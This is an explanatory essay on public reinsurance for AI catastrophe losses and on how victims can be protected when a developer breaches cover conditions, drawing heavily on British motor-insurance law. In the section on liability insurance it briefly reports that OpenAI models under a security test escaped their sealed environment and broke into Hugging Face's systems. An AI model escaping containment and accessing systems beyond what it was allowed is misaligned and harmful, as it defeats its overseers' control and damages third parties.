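# Protecting victims when an AI developer breaches the conditions of public reinsurance

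## What public reinsurance for AI would be, and what a breach puts at stake

Public reinsurance for artificial intelligence is a proposal for a government to promise to pay the part of a very large AI-caused loss that exceeds what private insurers and industry funds cover. In exchange, frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, would have to meet safety conditions, such as retesting a model after a major change. The United States already makes similar promises for nuclear accidents and terrorist attacks.

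The hard case is a developer that breaks a condition shortly before its model causes a disaster. A private insurer can often refuse to pay a policyholder who broke the terms, and that risk is one reason policyholders comply. But most of the people who need the money after an AI disaster would not be parties to the contract. They would have had no part in the breach and no way to find out about it, yet they would bear the loss if the payout were refused and the developer could not pay them from its own assets. Lawmakers have faced this problem in motor insurance, nuclear power and banking, and most of what anyone can say about it for AI has to come from how they dealt with it there.

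### Liability insurance, reinsurance and layers

A liability insurer collects a premium and in return pays the damages that its policyholder owes to someone else. The victim is a third party who has a legal claim against the policyholder but may never have dealt with it before. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was in roughly this position in July 2026, when OpenAI models undergoing a security test got out of their sealed environment and broke into its systems. Hugging Face had little leverage over OpenAI because it had no contract with the company, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington.

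Every insurance policy has a limit, which is the most the insurer will pay, and most policies have a deductible, which the policyholder pays first. An insurer that does not want to carry a large risk alone buys reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. For the largest risks, several payers divide the loss into a tower of layers, each a band of loss that one source pays. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes the American tower for nuclear accidents: ordinary insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry together pays about the next $13 billion, and the government is the top layer.

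Insurers also attach conditions to their cover. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) lists the usual tools: safety standards that clients must meet to get cover, lower premiums for safer clients, audits, and refusal to pay a client who violated the contract, for instance by acting recklessly. Insurers need these tools because someone who will not bear a loss has less reason to prevent it, which economists call moral hazard.

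Trout responds to the worry about moral hazard by arguing that frontier developers have too little reason to take care even without insurance, so cover with conditions attached could leave the public safer than no cover. The argument partly concerns competition and the underfunding of safety research. It also holds that a developer may be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full damages it owes, which is the point that matters most for victims.

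If a precaution lowers the probability of a disaster by *d*, and the disaster would cost *L*, the precaution is worth *d × L* to society. But shareholders can lose no more than the firm's value, *W*, so the precaution is worth at most *d × W* to them. If the disaster would cost five times what the firm is worth, owners who consider only their own money will decline any precaution that costs more than a fifth of its value to society. The firm would also be unable to compensate victims for losses beyond what it is worth.

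Whether insurers would correct this is disputed. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, and so has an interest in the answer. The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff studied the record of cyber insurance and were pessimistic. According to CSIS's summary of their findings, insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, kept their security requirements shallow and enforced them inconsistently. A condition that nobody checks does little about moral hazard or the judgment-proof problem, whether a state or a private insurer sets it.

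### Why anyone is discussing a public layer

As of September 2026, no government appeared to run a reinsurance scheme for AI losses. CSIS was still recommending that the US Congress prepare one in stages. China had perhaps moved closest. Guidelines issued by four Chinese agencies in March 2026 call for a national risk-reserve system to support specialised insurance in priority sectors, including AI, with three regions as pilot zones. The guidelines aim to speed up adoption of the technology, and their call for a reserve system is not a standing promise to pay for catastrophes.

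Interest in public reinsurance comes from a shortage of private cover. In April 2026 the news site The Information reported that American state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Some of the wording is very broad. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to bar any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS points out that a plaintiff's lawyer could then strip a defendant of cover merely by mentioning AI in the complaint.

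However, insurers that have approval to exclude AI may not do so. AIG has approval but has said that it has no current plans to use it. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) reports on a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which sorted insurers into those that exclude AI, those that expressly cover it, and the largest group, whose policies do not mention it. Standard exclusion clauses have been available since January 2026, but RAND had no data on how many insurers had adopted them, so the amount of cover that has disappeared is unknown. Policyholders whose policies do not mention AI may be insured, or may face a lawsuit over whether they are.

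The available insurance limits are small. Specialist AI insurers offer at most about $25 million to $50 million of cover per client. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance did not fully pay for, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

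That filing is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public sale of shares. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes its warning that after a catastrophic AI incident "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have enough capacity to cover the harm. Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable danger in a prospectus, so the warning alone is weak evidence, but people who sell insurance agree with it. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry lacked the capacity to cover model providers and could not afford one provider's mistake that turns into "1,000 or 10,000 losses". Insurance works by pooling risks that seldom cause losses at the same time, whereas a defect in a model that thousands of businesses use would affect them all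 at once.

Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two leading scholars of insurance law, argued in May 2026 that fears of a crisis would prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted", because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a dedicated market should grow, as the cyber insurance market did. They may well be right about everyday losses, such as when a chatbot mistakenly promises a customer a refund. Their argument is weaker for the correlated losses that Kalinich describes, which a public layer would exist to pay.

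The state may also already carry the risk. Trout and colleagues call government society's *de facto* insurer of last resort because it cannot credibly promise to withhold relief after a disaster, and firms and insurers can take less care as a result. An explicit promise of cover at least lets the government ask for something in return, such as the security requirements, transparency and contributions to the cost that Trout and colleagues mention. The published designs differ considerably in the conditions they would set, but a government that sets any conditions needs a way to deal with a developer that does not meet them.

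### Refusal, recourse and exclusion

"Losing cover" can mean several things, and they hurt different people.

In a refusal, the state finds that the developer broke a condition and declines to pay a claim for a loss that has already happened. The developer still owes its victims damages. If it can pay them in full, the victims are only paid later, and the developer bears the cost of its own breach. If it is judgment-proof, the victims bear whatever it cannot pay.

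With recourse, the state pays the victims first and then claims the money back from the developer, so the victims' compensation no longer depends on whether the developer can pay. If the developer cannot repay the full amount, taxpayers (or whoever funds the public layer) cover the rest.

Exclusion means the state removes the developer from cover for future losses. The state can do this before any accident occurs, and a missed test discovered by an inspector is enough. The effect on the developer depends on how badly it needs cover. CSIS gives an example from shipping. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut tankers carrying Iranian crude oil off from liability insurance, nearly all major oil ports demanded proof of such insurance, and Iran's exports plummeted. AI developers do not have to pass a similar insurance check to reach their customers. Unless a law or a major customer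 insists on cover, an excluded developer could continue operating uninsured, and the people its models injured next would be worse protected than before.

Trout suggests that AI developers could form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, but notes that American competition law would stop even this private insurer from excluding a developer arbitrarily. A state faces different obstacles. The most obvious is that it may depend on the firm it is threatening to exclude.

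### Who holds the contract

Strictly, reinsurance is a contract with an insurer. Writers on AI use the word, and the looser "backstop", for almost any state promise to cover losses beyond what private insurance covers. Such a promise could be made to the developer or to its insurer. The United States has both kinds. The federal terrorism programme protects insurers that sell terrorism cover, while the nuclear scheme protects the operators of power plants.

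If the developer holds the contract, a refusal to pay removes money that would have gone to its victims. They can then seek compensation only from the developer, and may recover little or nothing if it is judgment-proof (unable to pay what a court awards).

If the insurer holds the reinsurance contract, the state's refusal to pay affects the insurer first, because it owes the full amount of the developer's policy whether or not the state reimburses it. The victims still get paid as long as the insurer stays solvent. An insurer that could lose billions over a missed test also has a strong reason to check that the developer runs its tests. But this arrangement penalizes an insurer that may have done nothing wrong, so a cautious one would copy the state's conditions into its own policy. A breach that let the state refuse to pay would then let the insurer refuse too, and the victims would again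 be unprotected. Or the insurer might decline to sell the policy, which would defeat the purpose of the public layer.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a developer changes a widely used model, skips the re-test that its public cover requires, and releases the new version, which causes $50 billion of loss to third parties. A private insurer pays the first $0.5 billion and an industry pool pays the next $19.5 billion, both despite the breach. The public layer covers the remaining $30 billion, under a contract that the developer holds.

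The developer is worth $10 billion if a court breaks it up and sells the pieces, and $25 billion if it keeps operating, because its research team, models and customers can earn more together than apart. It has no other creditors, and of the three payers only the state has recourse against it.

A loss of $50 billion is large but plausible. Trout puts the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 at roughly $10 billion and the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 at some tens of billions. The developer in the example is poorer than some real ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as showing $131 billion on hand, more than twice the loss in the example. He also counts roughly $800 billion of commitments to buy computing power, and suppliers with claims under those contracts could compete with victims in a bankruptcy. So for a company like Anthropic, the judgment-proof problem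 would probably begin at a higher loss than in the example, and the assumption that there are no other creditors favors the victims.

The state's choices then come out as follows, in billions of dollars.

| Response to the breach | Victims receive | Victims go without | Net cost to the state | Owners keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to pay; victims' claims break up the firm | 30 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
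| Pay, and take no recourse | 50 | 0 | 30 | 25 |
| Pay, then recover by breaking up the firm | 50 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Pay, then recover the full value of the operating firm | 50 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

If the state refuses to pay, the victims collect $20 billion from the private insurer and the pool, plus $10 billion from the break-up of the firm, and $20 billion goes unpaid. The owners lose everything, as they would if the state paid the victims and took full recourse. Once the damages exceed what the firm is worth, refusal hurts the owners no more than recourse does and only shifts the $20 billion loss from the taxpayers to the victims.

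The best argument for refusing to pay after a breach is that the state may never recover the money from the developer. A government that relies on the developer's models, or fears job losses, could pay the $30 billion and then quietly drop its claim. The owners would keep a firm worth $25 billion after a disaster of their own making, and moral hazard would be at its worst. Refusal seems easier to enforce, since the state only has to withhold a payment. But a government that is unwilling to collect from one company may find it no easier to refuse injured people with $20 billion in uncompensated losses.

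If the skipped re-test would have cost $200 million and cut the chance of the disaster by half a percentage point, the developer should have run it, because it was worth $250 million to society (half a percent of $50 billion). But it was worth at most $125 million to the owners (half a percent of $25 billion), whether they expected refusal or full recourse. If they expected the state to pay and recover nothing from the developer, the test was worth nothing to them. Full recourse therefore only restores the incentive of an uninsured firm, which is still too weak. Closing the rest of the gap requires a measure that affects the developer before the accident, such as a higher premium or an inspector who can delay the release.

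Exclusion could work at that earlier stage, while the owners still have $25 billion to lose. But if the developer may not operate without public cover, excluding it after the disaster pushes its value down from $25 billion towards $10 billion, and the state could recover up to $15 billion less.

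## Compulsory motor insurance since 1930: paying the victim and recovering from the policyholder

Since 1930, British law has required drivers to insure against injuring other people. At first, insurers could often refuse an injured person's claim if the policyholder had broken the terms of the policy, for instance by lending the car to a friend it did not cover. Parliament gradually took most of that power away and let insurers recover what they paid from the policyholder instead. Motor insurance therefore provides some ninety years of experience with this kind of recourse, including cases in which it worked badly.

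### The Acts of 1930 and 1934

The Road Traffic Act 1930 made third-party insurance compulsory but left insurers largely free to decide what a policy covered. Section 38 dealt only with what policyholders did after an accident. It stopped insurers from rejecting a victim's claim because, for example, the policyholder had reported the crash late, but it still let them make the policyholder repay the money. Mr Justice Blair traced today's rights of recovery to that section in the High Court case *Wilkinson v Fitzgerald & Anor* (2009).

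Section 38 did not apply to conditions that limited the cover from the outset. In *Bright v. Ashfold* (1932), reported in Lloyd's Law Reports, a motorcyclist's policy excluded third-party claims whenever he carried a passenger without a sidecar. He carried one on the pillion, and prosecutors charged him with riding uninsured. The magistrates refused to convict, but the appeal judges held that section 38 did not apply to the condition. i-law's *Control of policy terms*, a chapter from a book on compulsory motor insurance, reports that Lord Chief Justice Hewart concluded the rider had no third-party cover while the passenger was behind him. Although the condition was a sensible safety rule, anyone he had hit on that ride would have had to seek damages from him alone.

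Section 10 of the Road Traffic Act 1934, in force from 1 January 1935, required insurers to pay judgments against their policyholders even when they had grounds to cancel the policy. Some insurers had been quick to use such grounds. In a case that i-law reports, a lorry killed someone on 9 June 1934, and the insurers repudiated the policy on 12 July because the owner had withheld information from them. The dead person's dependants sued about three weeks later. Lord Justice Goddard later remarked, in *Zurich General Accident and Liability Insurance Co Ltd v Morrison* (1942), that compulsory insurance was of little value if insurers could freely exclude common risks.

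The 1934 Act did not settle how to balance insurers' freedom to set their terms against victims' right to compensation. Channon (2017) describes this as a continuing difficulty in *Validity and Effect of Exclusion Clauses Against Third Parties in Motor Insurance*.

### What the 1988 Act requires

The current rules for England, Wales and Scotland are in Part VI of the Road Traffic Act 1988. Section 148 lists eight matters that an insurer cannot use to restrict compulsory cover, including the driver's age or health, the number of passengers, the time and place of driving, and the condition of the vehicle. An insurer can still write a policy that covers only roadworthy cars. But if the policyholder drives with failing brakes and hits a pedestrian, the insurer has to pay the pedestrian, and section 148(4) then lets it recover the payment from the policyholder. Conditions about conduct after the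 accident also have no effect on the victim's claim, but a clause that obliges the policyholder to repay the insurer remains valid.

Roadworthiness is the item on that list most like an AI developer's duty to retest a changed model. Under section 148, the insurer can still enforce the condition against the policyholder, who agreed to it, but cannot use it to avoid paying an injured pedestrian.

Under section 151, the insurer has a general duty to pay the judgment a victim obtains against the driver, if the law required the driver to insure against that liability. This duty applies even if the insurer was entitled to cancel the policy or has already done so. Newer rules also allow victims to claim directly against the insurer. For death and injury, the insurer pays the full amount with interest and costs, and for property damage it pays up to £1.2 million per accident. The section also treats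 the policy as if it covered every driver, so the insurer pays when an uninsured friend or a thief was driving, but it pays nothing to a passenger who got in knowing that the car was stolen.

Once it has paid the victim, the insurer can recover from an insured driver, under section 151(7), whatever it paid beyond its obligations under the policy. If a court awards a pedestrian £300,000 and the driver's breach meant that the insurer owed nothing under the policy, the insurer pays the £300,000 and can claim all of it back from the driver. If the policy did not cover the driver, the insurer can recover under section 151(8) from the driver or from an insured person who "caused or permitted" the driving.

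Subsection (8) can be harsh on the person who lent the car. In the Court of Appeal case *Churchill Insurance Company Ltd v Wilkinson & Ors* (2010), Lord Justice Waller cited a 2004 ruling that an owner has given permission even if they honestly believed that the driver had insurance. The insurer can therefore recover under this subsection without showing that the owner was careless. By contrast, an insurer may lose its right to recover for some breaches if the policyholder proves that the breach could not have increased the risk of the loss that occurred. This defence comes from the Insurance Act 2015, according to i-law.

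### Policies obtained by false statements

Section 152 sets out exceptions to the duty to pay. For example, the insurer owes nothing if nobody told it about the victim's lawsuit within seven days of its start. Until 2019, a much larger exception covered policies that the policyholder had obtained by making a false statement or withholding something important. The insurer could ask a court to declare that it was entitled to avoid the policy, that is, treat it as if it had never existed. The insurer could begin that action up to three months after the victim sued, as Crown Office Chambers' *The Motor Vehicles Compulsory Insurance Miscellaneous Amendments Regulations 2019* (2019) explains.

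The High Court's *Colley v Shuker & Ors* (2020) shows how this could affect a victim. Daniel Colley was 19 when a car in which he was a passenger crashed near Telford in March 2015. A spinal injury left him partly paralysed in all four limbs. The driver's father had taken out the policy, wrongly telling the insurer that he was the car's registered keeper and that only he and his partner would drive it. More than a year after the crash, the insurer sued the father and obtained its declaration within two months. That ended its obligation to pay Colley, who had made no statement to the insurer.

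European law had been moving in the opposite direction for two decades. A series of EU directives required member states to make motor insurance compulsory and to protect victims from certain policy exclusions. In *Bernáldez* (1996), the EU's Court of Justice considered a Spanish rule that excused a drunk driver's insurer from paying for the damage he had caused. The court held that the insurer had to pay the victims but could recover the money from the driver. The court's Advocate General, who gives an opinion before the judges decide, justified both results in passages that the High Court quoted in *RoadPeace v Secretary of State for Transport* (2017). He distinguished the insurer's relationship with the victim from its relationship with the policyholder. He reasoned that an insurer could owe more to the victim than to the policyholder, and that recovering the money was an acceptable consequence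 of the policyholder's carelessness.

*Fidelidade* (2017) extended this reasoning to policies that were void from the start. Someone in Portugal had falsely claimed to be a vehicle's owner and usual driver when taking out insurance. The Court of Justice held that national law could not let the insurer rely on that falsehood against accident victims. Section 152 allowed British insurers to do so through its declaration procedure. In the *RoadPeace* case, the British government conceded that this procedure was contrary to EU law, as 12KBW's *Motor insurance the death of a declaration* recounts.

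Since 1 November 2019, under the *Motor Vehicles (Compulsory Insurance) (Miscellaneous Amendments) Regulations 2019*, a declaration has protected the insurer only if the insurer obtained it before the accident. To avoid a victim's claim on this ground, an insurer now has to discover the false statement and win in court before the accident happens. The change did not help Colley, because it did not apply to earlier declarations. It is still in the 1988 Act, years after Britain left the EU.

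An insurer also owes nothing for an accident after a policy is cancelled, if the policyholder agreed to the cancellation or the policy allowed it. In the terms used for AI, British motor law allows exclusion but has almost abolished refusal. A public AI scheme on the same model could end a developer's cover for future losses once an inspector found a missed test. If a disaster happened before then, the state would have to pay and try to recover the money from the developer.

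### The Motor Insurers' Bureau

A duty on insurers to pay does not help someone injured by a driver who has no insurer. The Acts of 1930 and 1934 did not cover these victims, as Lord Bingham noted in the House of Lords case *Horton v. Sadler & Anor* (2006). Insurers filled this gap in 1946 by setting up the Motor Insurers' Bureau, a company that compensates these victims under agreements with the government. Every authorised motor insurer must belong to the Bureau and help fund it. Lord Bingham pointed out that the money ultimately comes from drivers who do buy insurance.

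The Bureau has paid the victims of uninsured drivers since 1946 and those of untraced drivers since 1969. It also pays when the driver has a policy that does not cover the journey, as when someone insured for "social, domestic and pleasure" use drives for business. So an injured person claims first from an insurer liable under its contract, then from one liable only under section 151, and finally from the Bureau. According to the Court of Appeal, insurers pay the vast majority of claims under the contract.

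The Bureau's protection has its own gaps. The Bureau can refuse to compensate a passenger who knew that the driver was uninsured, and until March 2017 its agreements excluded acts of terrorism. Victims also have to follow its procedures. The claimant in *Horton* was blameless in the accident, but his solicitors did not tell the Bureau about his lawsuit in time. The Bureau denied liability and demanded the return of the £3,675 it had already paid him. He had to start a second action and take it to the House of Lords to overcome the time limit.

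Colley turned to the Bureau after a judge struck out his claim against the insurer. He argued that the Bureau had to compensate him because section 152 had left a gap in the state's compulsory insurance system. The High Court agreed, even though Colley had known that the driver was uninsured. The Court of Appeal upheld the result in 2022, seven years after the crash, but the ruling decided only who was liable to pay him.

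An AI scheme would need a similar payer for people harmed by a developer that the state had excluded or that had never joined. It would be harder to finance because Britain spreads the cost of uninsured drivers over tens of millions of motorists, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier models, and a single loss could exceed what the other companies can afford.

### When the victim has to repay

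Recourse protects a victim only if someone else has to repay the insurer. Ben Wilkinson, aged 20, was a named driver on his mother's policy. In November 2005 he let a friend drive the car, though the friend had been drinking and was not insured. The friend lost control and hit an oncoming vehicle, severely injuring Wilkinson.

The insurer, Churchill, accepted that section 151 obliged it to pay the damages that the friend owed Wilkinson. But section 151(8) entitled it to recover the payment from any insured person who had permitted the driving, as Wilkinson had. Churchill wrote to Wilkinson's mother that a claim would be "rendered meaningless" because her son would have to reimburse whatever he received. The High Court heard that he could not claim from the Motor Insurers' Bureau either. The Bureau pays only unsatisfied judgments, and his would legally count as satisfied.

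Churchill's barristers defended this outcome with the same distinction that the Advocate General had drawn in *Bernáldez*. They argued that compensation was between the insurer and the victim, that recovery was between the insurer and the insured, and that the victim and the insured were the same man only by chance. Blair rejected the argument. Eight days earlier, another judge had accepted a similar one against Tracy Evans, who was badly hurt as a passenger on her own motorcycle. She had let a friend ride it without thinking about whether he was insured.

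The Court of Appeal heard both cases together. Waller did not think payment could realistically be separated from recovery here, because section 151(8) deprived the insured passenger of the benefit of the insurance. He also pointed to *Candolin*, a 2005 case from Finland in which the Court of Justice had held that a passenger's ownership of the car was irrelevant to how far a court could cut his compensation. But he was unsure how EU law would treat a passenger who knew that the driver was uninsured, and he referred the question to the Court of Justice.

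The Court of Justice ruled that national law could not automatically deny compensation to such a passenger, even one who had known. The Court of Appeal then had to reconcile section 151(8) with that ruling. It decided that recovery from an insured victim must be "proportionate" and depend on the circumstances of the case, according to the Law Gazette's *Motor insurance* (2012). An insurer can still recover some of the money, but no longer all of it automatically.

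The same problem could arise with AI if a public scheme covered the businesses that deploy a model as well as its developer. A hospital might ignore an instruction to update its diagnostic system and then lose a lot of money when the system fails. It would be both a victim of the defect and in breach of a condition. Full recourse against the hospital would cancel its own compensation. If the state also recovered what it had paid to the hospital's patients, the hospital might have to close. A rule of proportionate recovery allows judgment in such cases but makes the outcome harder to predict.

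### What happens when insurers try to recover

Some recovery claims succeed without much trouble. In *Royal & Sun Alliance plc v Hume* (2009), a Scottish case summarised by Lloyd's Law Reporter, a driver had broken a condition about giving notice to the insurer. The insurer paid the victim's judgment under section 151 and then claimed the money from the driver, whose policy required him to repay anything the insurer had paid only because of the Act. The court found that the breach had released the insurer from its contractual obligation, so the insurer was entitled to recover the money.

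The County Court at Southend (2024) decided *Markerstudy v H* in November 2024, and that case went very differently. A man had insured his Toyota Land Cruiser on condition that he and his family drove it no more than 8,000 miles a year. In August 2019 his wife collided with another car. The people in that car received a settlement of £101,159.19, and a Markerstudy company sued the husband for that sum because the couple had exceeded the mileage limit.

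The judge struck the claim out. The company that sued was a service company, not the insurer, and it had continued the claim even though the husband repeatedly pointed this out. The insurer was registered in Gibraltar and appeared to have left the Markerstudy group, and nobody produced proper evidence that it consented to join the case.

The claim under section 151 would have failed in any event, because the section applies only after a judgment and here the parties had settled. The judge thought Parliament might have intended this, since an insurer that plans to recover the money from someone else has less reason to fight the victim's claim. In this case, the wife maintained that the other driver was partly or wholly to blame. The judge added that insurers could easily meet the requirement by asking a court to record the settlement in a consent order.

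The company also claimed for breach of contract. Its barrister argued that if the couple had kept to the mileage limit, the car would not have been on the road that day. The judge found it more likely that the husband would have telephoned the insurer and paid for extra miles, so the accident would still have happened. He ordered the company to pay £42,000 plus VAT towards the husband's legal costs. The real insurer remained free to bring a new claim, and a county court ruling does not bind other courts.

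A state that had paid out $30 billion would presumably take more care over who was suing, but the problem with settlements would remain. Thousands of victims may want to settle quickly, and the developer will object if it has to repay sums it had no chance to dispute. A statute could let the state recover settlements as well as judgments, provided the developer had an opportunity to contest the amounts first.

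The reported cases establish when insurers may recover but give little idea of how much insurers collect. Blair thought it "obviously unlikely" that the uninsured driver who injured Wilkinson would be able to pay. Most drivers could not repay the cost of lifelong care, and a right to recover millions from someone like Wilkinson, whose parents had bought his car for £1,600, is worth very little.

German law usually limits what insurers can recover from policyholders to sums that an ordinary household might manage. If a policyholder breaks a duty that applies before the accident, such as the duty not to drive drunk, the insurer pays the victim and can recover at most €5,000. For breaches after the accident, the usual limit is €2,500, rising to €5,000 if the breach was deliberate and especially serious. The €5,000 limit does not apply to a driver who obtained the car through a crime, such as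 theft.

A cap on recourse makes sense for people who would be ruined by full recourse and could not pay most of the bill anyway. Limited liability already caps what a developer's shareholders can lose. A further cap would mainly protect owners who can afford to pay, and one as low as Germany's would remove the financial reason to comply with the condition.

British motor law also uses sanctions, as well as recourse, to make drivers comply. Part VI makes it an offence to drive uninsured, and a separate offence to be the registered keeper of an uninsured vehicle, even if nobody has an accident in it. The second offence carries a fixed penalty of £100, and the authorities can immobilise the car and eventually dispose of it. These sanctions are small compared with a serious injury claim, but they apply while the driver still has assets to lose.

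### Software updates and accidents at work

Parliament has already applied this method to breaches involving AI software. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the people injured without their having to prove negligence. Section 4 covers accidents that happen directly because the owner made software changes that the policy prohibits, or failed to install an update that they knew, or ought to have known, was safety-critical. The insurer must still pay third parties in full, but it can then recover the money from the owner to the extent that the policy allows.

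But the policy may exclude the owner's own injuries from such an accident. This exclusion is harsher than the proportionate approach in Wilkinson's case, though it applies only if the owner's neglect directly caused the crash. The Act also lets the insurer claim from anyone else responsible for the accident, which could include the manufacturer.

An owner who skips an update and a developer who skips a re-test both omit a safety step for software that can injure strangers. The owner only has to install a finished update, while the developer decides what to test and is often the only party able to judge whether a change was large enough to require testing. The "ought to know" standard is fairly simple to apply to a car owner who dismissed a dashboard warning. Applying it to a developer could take years of expert evidence, which is a further reason to pay the victims before that question is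 settled.

Employers' liability insurance uses the same method, but the policyholders are companies. The Employers' Liability (Compulsory Insurance) Act 1969 requires most British employers to insure against injuries to their staff. Under 1998 regulations, an insurer cannot reject an injured worker's claim on the grounds that the employer failed to take reasonable care or broke a safety law. The policy may still require the employer to repay the insurer. Workers cannot supervise their employer's compliance, just as the public cannot supervise an AI developer's.

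### Refusal and recourse compared

In the hypothetical AI disaster, refusal to pay costs the developer's owners no more than full recourse does. The same holds for losses and firms of other sizes. Let *S* be the loss in the public layer and *W* the amount the developer's assets would fetch in a break-up. If the state refuses to pay, the victims hold claims worth *S* against the developer, which pays them the smaller of *S* and *W*. If the state pays the victims and then uses its recourse, it holds a claim worth the same *S*, and the developer again pays the smaller of *S* and *W*.

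In the example *S* is $30 billion and *W* is $10 billion, so the developer loses $10 billion under either refusal or recourse. With recourse, the victims receive their full $50 billion, and the state recovers $10 billion of the $30 billion it paid. A developer with $40 billion of assets would pay $30 billion either way, to the victims or to the state, so refusal adds no deterrence for either firm.

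This result depends on the government pursuing its claim. If the owners think there is a 40 percent chance that the government will drop it, their expected loss falls from $10 billion to $6 billion. Uncompensated victims would be less likely than the government to drop a claim. Motor insurance mostly avoids this problem because the right of recourse belongs to a private company that wants its own money back. A government could reduce this risk by transferring the claim to an independent body, or by promising part of the proceeds to the private insurer and the pool, which in the example have no recourse of their own.

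The result also assumes that the state's claim ranks where the victims' claims would have ranked in a bankruptcy. Suppose that the developer has $20 billion of assets and owes $30 billion to victims and $10 billion to a bank. If the state refuses to pay and the victims' claims rank equally with the bank's, each creditor receives half of what it is owed, so the victims get $15 billion and the bank gets $5 billion. If the state pays the victims and its claim against the developer has that same rank, the state recovers $15 billion and the bank still gets $5 billion. But if the law ranks the state's claim behind the bank's, the bank gets its full $10 billion and the state recovers only $10 billion. The owners lose everything in each case, but a bank that expects full repayment has no reason to ask, before it lends, whether the developer runs its safety tests. The statute that creates the public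 layer can prevent this by giving the state's claim the rank that the victims' claims would have had.

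## Claims made directly against the wrongdoer's insurer, 1930 to today

A British motor insurer has to pay a victim's judgment even if the policyholder broke the policy's terms. Few other insurers have such a duty. An ordinary liability policy is a contract between the insurer and the policyholder, so an injured person has a claim against the wrongdoer, and only the wrongdoer has a claim against the insurer. This works while the wrongdoer is solvent and passes the money on, but an AI developer might go bankrupt after a very large loss.

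### The original injustice and the Act of 1930

Before 1930, English law treated an insurance payout like any other asset of a bankrupt policyholder. Suppose a company owed £10,000 to an injured worker and £90,000 to its suppliers, and its only asset was a £10,000 insurance payout for the worker's injury. Every creditor would receive ten pence in the pound, so the worker would get £1,000 and the suppliers would share £9,000 that the company had only because the worker was hurt. Courts applied this rule in two cases reported in 1928. *Third Parties* (2001), a report by Britain's official law reform bodies, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, cites these cases as the background to the 1930 legislation.

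The Third Parties (Rights against Insurers) Act 1930 transferred an insolvent policyholder's rights against the insurer to the victim. The worker in the example could now claim the full £10,000, and the suppliers got no share of it. About 30 percent of the litigation under the Act concerned claims against employers, and the Law Commissions noted that the claimants were often vulnerable people, such as injured former employees of defunct companies.

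The Act was slow and expensive to use. Victims had to establish the policyholder's liability, and its exact amount, before they could sue the insurer. If the policyholder was a dissolved company, they first had to ask a court to restore it to the register of companies so that there was someone to sue. The courts had granted all 1,299 restoration applications that the Law Commissions examined, so the step protected nobody. Yet in 1989 the House of Lords held that a Mrs Bradley could not claim from her former employer's insurer because she had applied too late to have the company restored.

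### What the 2010 Act changed

The UK Parliament's *Third Parties (Rights against Insurers) Act 2010*, in force since August 2016, lets the victim sue the insurer alone. A court can decide in one case whether the policyholder was liable, for how much, and whether the policy covers it. Victims can also find out early whether a claim is worth bringing, because anyone who holds information about the insurance must answer their written request within 28 days. They can ask who the insurer is, what the policy covers, whether the insurer has denied liability and, if the payout is capped, how much of it the insurer has already paid to others.

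The Act also deals with companies that restructure their debts instead of closing, which a developer with valuable staff and models would probably try to do. Under the 1930 Act, if creditors agreed to accept 40 percent of what they were owed, the insurer might also have owed the victim only 40 percent. Now the victim can claim the full insured amount from the insurer, whatever the other creditors accept. A clause that ends the cover when the policyholder becomes insolvent has no effect.

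A lender may still come before the victim if the company has given it a fixed charge over the company's insurance payouts, meaning a first claim on them. In 2001 the Law Commissions knew of no case in which a lender had enforced such a charge over a liability policy. Lenders to a developer that borrows tens of billions of dollars might well try to enforce one.

### A transferred right keeps its defects

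Victims receive only the rights the policyholder had. If the policyholder lied when it applied for cover or broke an important condition, the insurer can use that as a defence against the victim. Lord Justice Harman said in 1967 that a victim cannot "pick out the plums and leave the duff behind". The i-law chapter *Third party victim's right of direct action against insurers* explains that motor victims are better off because their claim depends on the judgment against the driver rather than on the policy.

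The 2010 Act removes only three defences, which the Ministry of Justice's *Explanatory Notes* (2010) to the Act call technical. A victim can satisfy some conditions in the policyholder's place, for instance by telling the insurer about the claim in time. The insurer cannot demand help from a policyholder who has died or a company that no longer exists, and it usually cannot insist that the policyholder pay the victim first. None of this would help the victims of a developer that released a model without a required re-test, because they cannot go back and run the test.

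The Law Commissions had also asked whether insurers should lose more of their defences, for example where insurance was compulsory or where someone had been killed or injured. Many respondents agreed that insurers could escape liability too easily. But most thought this was a problem for insurance law as a whole, and that a victim who takes over a policy should be in the same position as the policyholder. That view is reasonable for a private policy that nobody had to buy, since without it the victim would have had only a claim against a bankrupt policyholder. It is less persuasive for a public scheme meant partly to protect third parties.

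The wording of a policy can decide who bears the consequence of a breach. In British employers' liability insurance, a "claw-back" clause makes the employer repay the insurer. A Scottish court held in 2001 that an insurer could not use such a clause to reduce what it owed to the victim of an insolvent employer. The Law Commissions explained that the duty to reimburse is not one of the rights that pass to the victim, so it stays with the employer. An AI policy could likewise require a developer that misses a re-test to repay the insurer. The breach would then leave victims' claims intact, whereas a breach that entitled the insurer to refuse payment would defeat their claims too.

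### Clauses that make the policyholder pay first

Shipowners insure many of their liabilities through mutuals called protection and indemnity clubs. Club rules commonly require a member to pay the claimant before the club reimburses the member. For a solvent shipowner, this requirement mostly affects timing, and the clubs do not always insist on it.

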